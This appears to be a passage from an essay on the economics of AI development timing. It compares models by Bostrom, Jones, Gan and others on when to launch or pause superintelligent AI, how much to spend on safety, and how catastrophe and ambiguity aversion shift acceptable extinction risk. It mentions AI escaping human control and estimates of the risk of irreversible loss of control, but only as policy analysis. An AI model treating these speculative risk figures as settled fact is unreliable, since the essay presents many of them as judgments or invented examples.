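He uses a constant death rate of 1/40 a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years, which is about right. This works for the choice between launching now and never, where only the total number of years matters. But a choice about timing depends on how many people die during the wait, and the constant rate overstates that number because most people alive today are young and most of their deaths are decades away. At 2.5% a year, 22% of people would die in ten years, while the true figure is about 9%.

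Putting 0.76% into the formula lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19% to 6%. However, a constant rate of 0.76% is too low in the long run, since it implies that people will live another 130 years on average. A better approximation starts at 0.76% and rises by 3.7% a year as today's population ages, which matches both the current number of deaths and the average of 40 remaining years. The stopping rule still holds if m₀ is the death rate at the time. The table shows the best delays if the launch risk falls by 10% a year. Only the first column uses Bostrom's inputs, and he does not make the calculations in the other two.

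| Initial risk | 2.5% die each year | 0.76% die each year | 0.76%, rising as people age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 4.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 15 years |

The correction matters most when safety progress is slow. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 2% a year, accounting for the rising death rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 15 years. This does not justify refusing AI, because the delays are still short compared with the life that a successful launch might bring.

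The best delay for an individual also varies widely with age. With American death rates, an initial risk of 50% and 10% yearly progress, an 80-year-old would do best to wait about two years and a 20-year-old nearly thirty.

### What caution adds

Discounting lengthens the wait. With a discount rate ρ, the highest acceptable launch risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r), because the distant years a launch would add count for less, while a death at launch would come soon. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. With 10% yearly progress and a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's chooser would still refuse to launch at a risk above 34% even if life afterwards were infinitely good, because waiting would make that life more likely.

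The table adds Bostrom's assumptions one at a time, ending with risk aversion about length of life. The figures come from putting these assumptions into his formulas.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 2.5% die each year | 20% risk, rising death rate | 50% risk, 2.5% die each year | 50% risk, rising death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 0.7 years | 8.4 | 9.4 | 14.9 |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 16.5 |
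| Also, life twice as good after launch | none | 2.2 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Also, γ = 0.26 for length of life | 1.1 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 11.5 |

Risk aversion of this kind adds one or two years to the wait, while correcting the death rate adds two to eight. So Bostrom is right that a plausible aversion to risk in lifespan doesn't change his results much, but they are more sensitive to the death rate, which he doesn't vary in these models.

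Aversion to risk in consumption has a much larger effect. Jones leaves out the option of waiting, but it is easy to add to his one-off model. Suppose the extinction risk is 10% today and falls by 10% a year, consumption grows by 2% a year before launch and 10% a year afterwards, and the other assumptions stay the same. The table shows the best delay, with the risk at launch in brackets.

| What AI brings | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
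|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 5 years (5.8%) | 22 years (1.0%) | 37 years (0.2%) |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 1 year (9.1%) | 6.5 years (5.0%) | 7.6 years (4.5%) |

Someone with γ = 2 or 3 loses little by delaying AI for growth's sake alone, since ordinary growth will soon provide most of the utility that AI could add. If AI would also halve mortality, their preferred delay falls to between six and eight years at either value of γ, because people would die during each year of delay whom AI could have saved.

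### A six-month pause

Houlden's extension of Jones's running-time model seems to give the opposite result. In it, each year of using the AI brings 30% growth and a 1% extinction risk. A six-month pause lowers that yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases it lowers that value, by about 0.4% at worst.

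The results differ because people in this model can protect themselves by switching the AI off. People with a high γ run it for only a few years, so their total risk is small and they gain little from a safer AI. In the one-off model, a launch exposes everyone to the whole risk at once, and waiting is the only protection. The one-off model seems closer to the fear that a superintelligence would escape human control, since people could not then switch it off.

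Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In some cases the best pause was 5 or 13 years, which cut the risk from 1% to 0.6% or 0.27% respectively. In cases with a high γ, it was best not to pause at all. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made the program settle on local optima, and that the corrected version finds pauses that the original missed. His original finding that people with a high γ should never pause therefore deserves little weight.

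He also warns that merely stopping is unlikely to make AI safer. In all these models, r stands for safety research that somebody has to carry out, so r would be near zero in a pause that also halted safety work.

### Early or late?

Bostrom argues that a year of safety research will be most valuable just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then slower progress as researchers use up the easiest ideas.

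An invented example shows how much the timing of a pause could matter. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system first exists, then falls at a rate of 90% a year for four months, by 50% over the next year and by 10% a year after that. A 16-month pause that starts when the system first exists lowers the risk to 4.6%, which is low enough to justify launching under either the 2.5% death rate or the rising one. A 16-month pause before the system exists, when the risk falls by 10% a year, would lower it only to 17%.

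Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and it is sometimes better to hurry through the earlier stage to reach the productive one sooner. If almost-finished systems made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build bioweapons, the pause should be shorter. But if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, about as many people would die during a 50-year wait as would now die during a wait of less than ten years.

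Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a system is. In another of Bostrom's models, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. After a single pass the average risk drops to about 20%, and after a single failure it rises to about 80%, even before any further safety work. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't, rather than fix a date in advance. This plan works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

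Information gained before launch is especially valuable here because extinction cannot be undone. If a mistake were reversible, people could launch the system, learn from the damage and correct it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its costs are irreversible. That holds even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk, because waiting keeps both options open and launching does not.

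### A twelve-month pause

A more detailed model supports pausing but is less favourable to pausing late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable AI, and safety research. It covers the period from when an AI can do all software engineering until AI outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that they are judgments, not estimates.

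If the company stops capability research for the first 12 months, moves that computing power to safety research and then follows its original development path a year late, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. The pause works well because an early model is not very dangerous to keep running, and everything researchers learn from it makes later models safer.

The benefit of a pause depends heavily on how the company uses the time. A 12-month pause in which all the computing power goes to customers lowers the risk by only 12 points, even if it starts in month ten, the best time for such a pause. Late pauses can be harmful because three-quarters of the danger in the full-speed scenario falls in the last three months, when just keeping the current model running is hazardous. A short pause that moves research computing to safety no longer helps after month 16.7.

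Gan also tests conditions that favour waiting. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early is useless for later models, the best time to start the pause is month nine, which gives a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for starting at once. With only one of these conditions, waiting is at most trivially better. Gan disagrees with Bostrom less than it seems, because the model starts late in development, when AI can already do all of a software engineer's work.

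Readers who think 75% is far too high can scale the scenario down. If the full-speed risk were 10% and everything else stayed in proportion, the same pause would reduce it to about 1.2%. A one-year pause this effective would be worthwhile at any full-speed risk above about 0.8% for people who count only those alive today and expect AI to end nearly all ordinary deaths. That threshold is low, which suggests that the main dispute is over whether a pause would work so well.

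Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If it doesn't reduce it at all, some ways of slowing down increase the risk, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. One proposal would cap the share of computing power that goes to capability research by reserving fixed shares for customers and safety. In the scenario, this raises the risk by 5.4 points if safety research has no effect.

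The same uncertainty limits what a regulator can promise. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling on the risk that each company may run in a month, with 1% as an example. Gan uses a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and allows a delay of at most a year. A regulator can guarantee both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69%, the regulator could meet both by having the company spend a year on safety research alone and then put all its spare computing power into safety while it developed the later models. That would leave an 8% risk, and customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A monthly ceiling alone is weak protection, because the risk would add up to 77% if all three companies stayed at the limit for 30 months.

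### How pauses go wrong

In practice, a pause would depend on governments and rival companies. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some of these would leave the danger unchanged. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, and badly written rules might add paperwork without improving safety.

Some delays would put the technology in worse hands. Development could move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempted national security. Countries might cheat on an agreement to delay or go to war over accusations of cheating. Enforcement might require a powerful surveillance system.

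Suppose a two-year pause would cut a 10% risk to 8.1% if it worked, but if it failed, a less careful developer would launch at a 15% risk. People who count only those alive today should accept the two-year delay only if it brings the expected risk below about 8.7%. The pause would therefore need more than a 90% chance of working.

AI could also advance dangerously fast after a pause because computer hardware kept improving during it. Gan's results partly contradict this. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company then has more computing power and passes through the most dangerous stages more quickly. But this result assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If faster advances are more dangerous than slower ones, the pause could raise the risk.

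A temporary pause might also become permanent, because officials might always find a reason to put off the launch for another year. If AI would end ageing and carries a 10% risk of extinction, a 1% chance that the pause never ends is as bad for people alive today as 17 months of delay. Someone with γ = 2 who expects growth to be AI's only benefit would hardly mind a permanent pause, since at that risk they would prefer never to launch.

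Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead. It needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that nobody knows who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months. A government ban could last longer but would be harder to lift, and an international ban would be harder still. He sees more promise in limited agreements, such as one in which the United States and China both stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

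He also accepts that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund safety research as a milder alternative.

### Paying for safety

Spending money can also make AI safer, with or without a delay. In Jones's model, people choose what share of their income to give up for about ten years to lower a one-off extinction risk at the end of that time, considering only their own lives. Spending more is worthwhile until the consumption lost by spending one more dollar is worth as much as the safety it buys. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of them.

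In his main example, the risk is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. In the March 2025 draft, he finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

I don't think his assumptions support that figure. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower each person's chance of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per statistical life. Even the first 1% of a year's GDP would cost $850 per person and buy only about $350 worth of safety. The mistake seems to be that the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years' income, which makes safety look ten times better value than it is.

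With the units matched, his formula justifies no spending at a 1% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4%, and the best share of GDP is about 8% for a 5% risk and 16% for a 10% risk. His finding that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile in most cases has the same problem, because he considers only risks of 0% to 2%.

The case for spending much more than the world does now to reduce AI risk is still strong if the higher estimates of that risk are right. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The first dollars may also achieve more than he assumes, since little money has gone into the problem so far. Giving weight to future generations justifies spending still more.

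Jones notes that Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk without counting future generations. If each statistical life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of about 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 trillion to the United States alone.

Curvature in consumption (γ) matters much less for how much to spend on reducing the risk than for the decision to launch. At a risk of 10%, with the units matched, the best share of GDP to spend is 18% with γ = 1, 16% with γ = 2 and 14% with γ = 3. The share falls slightly as γ rises because giving up consumption hurts more. People who disagree about whether to accept the risk can therefore agree on roughly how much to spend on reducing it.

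### "A year or two"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, he argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could allow a year or two for safety work: making models pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them.

The table shows how far a 10% extinction risk would have to fall to make such a delay worthwhile. The first three rows use Jones's one-off model. The last row counts only people alive today and assumes the rising death rate and an end to ageing.

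| What AI would bring | Cut needed for one year | Cut needed for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ = 1 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | none | none |
| 10% growth and half the mortality, γ = 2 | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 1,400 years of life | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

The second row needs no cut because someone with γ = 2 would rather refuse AI than accept a 10% risk for growth alone. If safety work removed 10% of the risk each year, the cuts would be 1.0 and 1.9 points, so the delay would be worthwhile in every row. At 5% a year, the cuts would be 0.5 and about 1.0 points, and whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on what people expected AI to bring. Impartial choosers who expect a long future would accept the delay for a far smaller cut.

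A second year of delay would be harder to get than the first. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader might therefore manage a year's delay alone. In a second year, the rival would be ahead unless it had also agreed to slow down, and the risk would then depend on how careful the rival was.

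## What if the fear is of losing everyone at once, or of unknown odds?

A launch delayed by a year or two could still kill everyone at once, and most of the calculations so far give no extra weight to losing everyone together. In Jones's model, for instance, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones says the common instinct that the extinction risk is worse "could lead to more conservative cutoffs", but he doesn't calculate them.

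### Deaths that come together

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. Suppose a president and a vice-president must fly to a ceremony, and each flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If they share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly separately, that chance falls to 0.01%, but there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, so someone averse to catastrophe would send them separately.

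Bunching deaths is not always worse, though. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of them defective, should fly together, because each person's chance of survival is the same either way and nobody is left to mourn if they crash. Extinction would also leave no mourners, but it resembles the cases where bunching is worse in that nobody would be left to carry on.

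Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Suppose two people face independent risks of death of 15% and 5%, and a planner can equalise the risks at 10% each. Equalising them raises the chance that both die from 0.75% to 1%, and the chance that neither dies from 80.75% to 81%. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved more generally that anyone who prefers to balance individual risks in this way must be risk-seeking about the number of deaths.

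His proof assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, object that this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, and they work out when the conflict persists for linked risks. In an AI extinction, everyone dies or nobody does, so everyone already faces the same risk and a planner cannot spread it more evenly. The conflict with fairness is then about outcomes. If 10% of people die, they fare much worse than the survivors, whereas in an extinction everyone fares the same. A planner who cared enough about equal outcomes would prefer a 10% chance of extinction to the death of 10% of people, but few people would count this equality in extinction's favour.

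Welfare rules can include catastrophe aversion. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, use a rule that, as Rheinberger and Treich present it, gives each possible outcome the value

W = [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…(1 − εu_N)] / ε

where u is each person's welfare, with zero for the dead, and ε sets the strength of the aversion. Take ten people with a welfare of 1 each and an ε of 0.1. One certain death lowers W by 0.39, while a 10% chance that all ten die lowers it by 0.65, so the gamble is about 1.7 times as bad. A drawback of such rules is that the value of saving one person depends on how many others are alive, even if the policy doesn't affect them. The first death among the ten costs 0.39 and the last costs 1.

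### Do people have this attitude?

Most surveys suggest that people don't think many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over separate accidents. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point towards accepting catastrophe, three show aversion to it and three are mixed. One of these studies surveyed 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents worse.

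Survey answers vary with the setting. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) found that most people would rather lose one unidentified person for certain than expose everyone in the group to a small independent risk. With a group of 100, 100 of 118 people chose the certain loss, but when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk. A survey about nuclear accidents found strong aversion to catastrophe, but one about road accidents found none. Twenty-two senior French officials were strongly averse to catastrophe, perhaps because they were responsible for public safety.

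Some of the evidence that people accept catastrophe is really evidence about fairness. In a study by Keller and Sarin, 53 people decided how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving the serum only to the northern half would leave northerners with a 5% risk and southerners with 15%. All but one chose equal doses, which counts as accepting catastrophe because it spreads out the possible death tolls slightly more. But the standard deviation of the number of deaths is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 without, a difference nobody would notice. The participants' views on which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

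Most of these questions also involved fewer than 1,000 people, whose deaths would not threaten humanity's future. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that going from 80% to everyone was a greater loss than going from no deaths to 80%. That share rose to about half when the researchers reminded people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three-quarters when they added that the survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future. Much of the special horror of extinction therefore seems to come from the loss of later generations, which an impartial evaluation already counts.

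### An extra loss for extinction

Jones's model gives extinction a value of zero. To add catastrophe aversion, suppose that extinction instead has a value of −kV₀, where V₀ is the value of the future without AI and V₁ its value if AI succeeds. Launching is better if (1 − δ)V₁ − δkV₀ is greater than V₀, so the acceptable risk is

δ* = (V₁ − V₀) / (V₁ + kV₀)

If k is zero, this is Jones's formula. His cutoff for an AI that brings 10% growth and halves mortality is 29%, which means that V₀ is 71% of V₁. With k = 1, the cutoff falls to 0.29/1.71, or 17%. The table also applies the formula to two other cases.

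| Extra loss k | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 10% growth and half the mortality, γ = 2 | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 29% | 97% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 17% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 25% |

A modest k makes a large difference in the first two cases and hardly any in the third, where a loss equal to 40 years of life is small next to a gain of 1,360 years.

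Nobody has measured k, but the judge Richard Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe* provides a rough guide. To reflect the horror of extinction, he valued the lives of 12 billion people in 2100 at $28 million each, or $336 quadrillion. The US Environmental Protection Agency's figure was about $8 million per life when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. If the whole difference reflected horror, k would be 2.5 and Jones's 29% would fall to about 10%. Some of the difference could reflect the greater wealth of people in 2100, which would make k smaller.

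The extra loss also raises the question of whether a planner may overrule everyone. Suppose the risk is 20% and everyone would accept up to 29% for their own sake. A planner with k = 1 would refuse a launch that every citizen wants. Rheinberger and Treich mention that any welfare rule based on the final pattern of deaths has this drawback. The drawback disappears if k represents the citizens' own wish for humanity to continue, because they would then refuse the launch themselves.

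*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also counts ruin as an explicit loss, in a model of two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. A planner acting for both rivals should deploy AGI only if its value is greater than

[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π

where I is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that it goes safely, and D is each rival's loss from ruin. If deployment costs nothing and the risk is 10%, AGI must be worth at least 22% of D. At a risk of 50%, it must be worth twice D. The planner counts D twice because both rivals would suffer it. Without a planner, the model implies that the actors most worried about ruin, and most distrustful of their rival's safety measures, have the strongest incentive to race.

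So a great fear of extinction favours whichever path makes extinction less likely, which isn't always slowing down. Suppose that refusing AI carries a 10% chance of extinction from other causes, that a successful AI would remove this risk, and, for simplicity, that the extinction would be immediate. In the case with halved mortality, the highest acceptable risk from AI is now 36% with k = 0, 25% with k = 1 and 13% with k = 10. As k grows, this cutoff approaches 10% instead of zero.

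### Giving more weight to the worse outcome

A person can also be cautious in weighing probabilities, like the coin-tosser in the opening section who treated a one-half chance as a quarter. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule of this kind as rational. Under her rule, a gamble with two outcomes is worth the value of the worse outcome plus r(p) times the possible improvement, where p is the chance of the better outcome. If r(p) = p², a 90% chance of success counts as 81%.

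When extinction is worth zero, launching is better if (1 − δ)² × V₁ is greater than V₀, so

δ* = 1 − √(V₀ / V₁)

Jones's cutoff falls from 29% to 1 − √0.71, or about 16%. Bostrom's falls from 97% to 1 − √(40/1,400), or 83%. The cutoff for 10% growth alone, with γ = 2, falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. This caution does not depend on curvature in utility, so it applies even to someone who values every year of life equally.

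Bostrom's lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years are averages, so how long people live is uncertain with or without AI. If people face a constant yearly risk of death, as in his model, the rule halves the value of both lifespans and the cutoff stays at 83%. If people could count on exactly 40 years without AI, the cutoff would be 76%.

The rule also makes a planner averse to catastrophe when it is applied to the number of survivors. Losing 10% of people for certain leaves 90% of the value, while a 10% chance of losing everyone leaves 81%.

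In experiments with money, people who distort probabilities usually give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. With the weights Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated for losses in 1992, a 1% risk counts as about 4%. If extinction is weighted this way and success gets the remaining weight, the cutoff for growth alone falls from 4.9% to about 1.4%. Jones's 29% cutoff falls only to about 25%, and Bostrom's 97% cutoff rises above 99%. But surveys have not found the widespread aversion to rare disasters we would expect if people treated risks to life this way, and Rheinberger and Treich conclude that other psychological factors probably outweigh the effect of this weighting.

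Buchak's rule gives awkward results when a decision is made in stages, because the possibility that AI never becomes powerful affects the choice, as it would not under expected utility. Suppose there is an even chance that AI stays weak, in which case the future is worth V₀ whether or not they launch. Someone who must commit in advance would accept an extinction risk of at most 8.7% if AI becomes powerful. If they wait until they know that it has become powerful, they would accept 16%. At a risk of 10%, they would therefore vote against the launch today and for it later, although they had learned nothing more about its danger. Critics think this shows that the rule is irrational. Buchak thinks it can be reasonable to care about the overall spread of a gamble's possible outcomes, so the same option may deserve a different value as part of a different gamble.

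If extinction is more likely without AI than with it, the rule strengthens the case for launching. In the earlier invented example, humanity had a 93% chance of surviving the century with AI and an 82% chance without it. Someone who used ordinary expected utility would choose AI even if it made survivors' lives up to 12% worse. With r(p) = p², the two chances count as 87% and 67%, and the same person would accept lives up to 23% worse.

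The result also depends on extinction being the worst outcome. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that if a vast and miserable future is possible, someone who cares about the far future and gives extra weight to the worst cases could prefer extinction. So under Buchak's rule, a small chance that AI brings lasting misery would be a further reason to refuse it, while a similar chance of such misery without AI would be a reason to launch it.

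### When nobody knows the odds

All these rules need a probability of extinction, and nobody has a reliable one. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described how many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black, and have the same preference when betting on black. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

Knowing each person's risk doesn't tell us how large the combined loss might be. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) considers a planner who has this problem because they don't know how people's losses are related. If all we knew was that AI gave each person a 10% risk of death, the result could be 800 million certain deaths, a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something in between. A catastrophe-averse planner who prepared for the worst would act as if there were a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

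One cautious rule is to judge each option by the worst probability that seems plausible. Suppose the launch risk could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, and the acceptable risk is Jones's 29%. Someone who uses the midpoint, 20.5%, would launch, but someone following the cautious rule would plan for 40% and refuse.

Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning under Uncertainty*, notes that economists have generally assumed that a planner knows enough to identify the best policy. Planners who don't could instead minimise their greatest possible regret. Suppose success is worth 100, refusing is worth 71, and the risk is somewhere between 1% and 40%. If they launch and the risk was 40%, the launch was worth 60, which is 11 less than refusing. If they refuse and the risk was 1%, they gave up a launch worth 99, which is 28 more than refusing. Launching has the smaller maximum regret, so under this rule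 they should launch. In this gamble, the rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the ordinary cutoff of 29%, so they would refuse if the range ran from 1% to 60%. Two people who both admit that they don't know the odds can reach opposite decisions, depending on which rule they use.

Planning for the worst favours refusing AI only if the future without AI is better understood. Suppose only survival matters and AI's extinction risk is between 5% and 15%. If the risk without AI is between 10% and 12%, the worst case is 15% with AI and 12% without it, so the rule rejects AI even though AI looks slightly safer on average (10% against 11%). If the risk without AI is instead between 2% and 20%, the average is still 11%, but the worst case is 20%, so the rule favours AI.

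Current estimates suggest that the risk from AI is less well understood than other risks. The estimates already mentioned range from about 0.1% over a century to somewhat under 20% for other causes, but from below 0.01% to 25% for AI, or 75% for losing control of it at full speed. If only survival counts, the worst-case rule therefore favours refusing. Someone sure that AI would bring 1,400 years of life would launch even at 75%, but the benefits are uncertain too. If the worst plausible success brings only faster growth, a chooser with γ = 2 would refuse if the risk exceeded 4.9%. People may also overestimate how well they understand the world without AI, since past experience is a poor guide to weapons that don't exist yet.

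Unknown odds also give a reason to delay even if the delay doesn't make AI safer. Suppose two years of testing would narrow the estimated extinction risk from 1–40% to 15–25%. The midpoint barely changes, so someone who goes by the average would have gained nothing, but someone who plans for the worst would go from refusing to launching. If the tests instead narrowed the range to 35–40%, the delay would have kept the person who goes by the average from launching by mistake.

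A serious weakness of the worst-case rule is that the decision depends entirely on the most extreme estimate anyone takes seriously. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, finds a related problem. A utilitarian planner who wants to combine people's different beliefs, but worries that those beliefs are distorted, ends up adopting a single individual's belief instead. Suppose three forecasters put the risk from AI at 1%, 10% and 60%. Their average is 24%, which is below Jones's 29%. A planner who had to follow one forecaster would launch if that was either of the first two and refuse if it was the third. So worrying about mistaken forecasts doesn't guarantee a cautious decision.

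It is unclear whether people are averse to ambiguity about disasters. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) cites work by Berger and Bosetti that found policymakers to be generally averse to ambiguity. But Rheinberger and Treich report that in experiments people tend to prefer unknown odds when they face losses or unlikely events, and extinction could be both a loss and an unlikely event.

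If citizens and planners have different attitudes to uncertainty, someone has to decide whose attitude counts. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) argues that if a planner knows that a citizen, Ann, would take an uncertain option to improve her expected life, the planner has no good reason to impose caution on her. This is persuasive for a medical treatment that only Ann would receive. But launching advanced AI for Ann's sake would also endanger her cautious neighbour, and holding it back for the neighbour's sake would deny Ann the chance of a longer life that she wanted to take.
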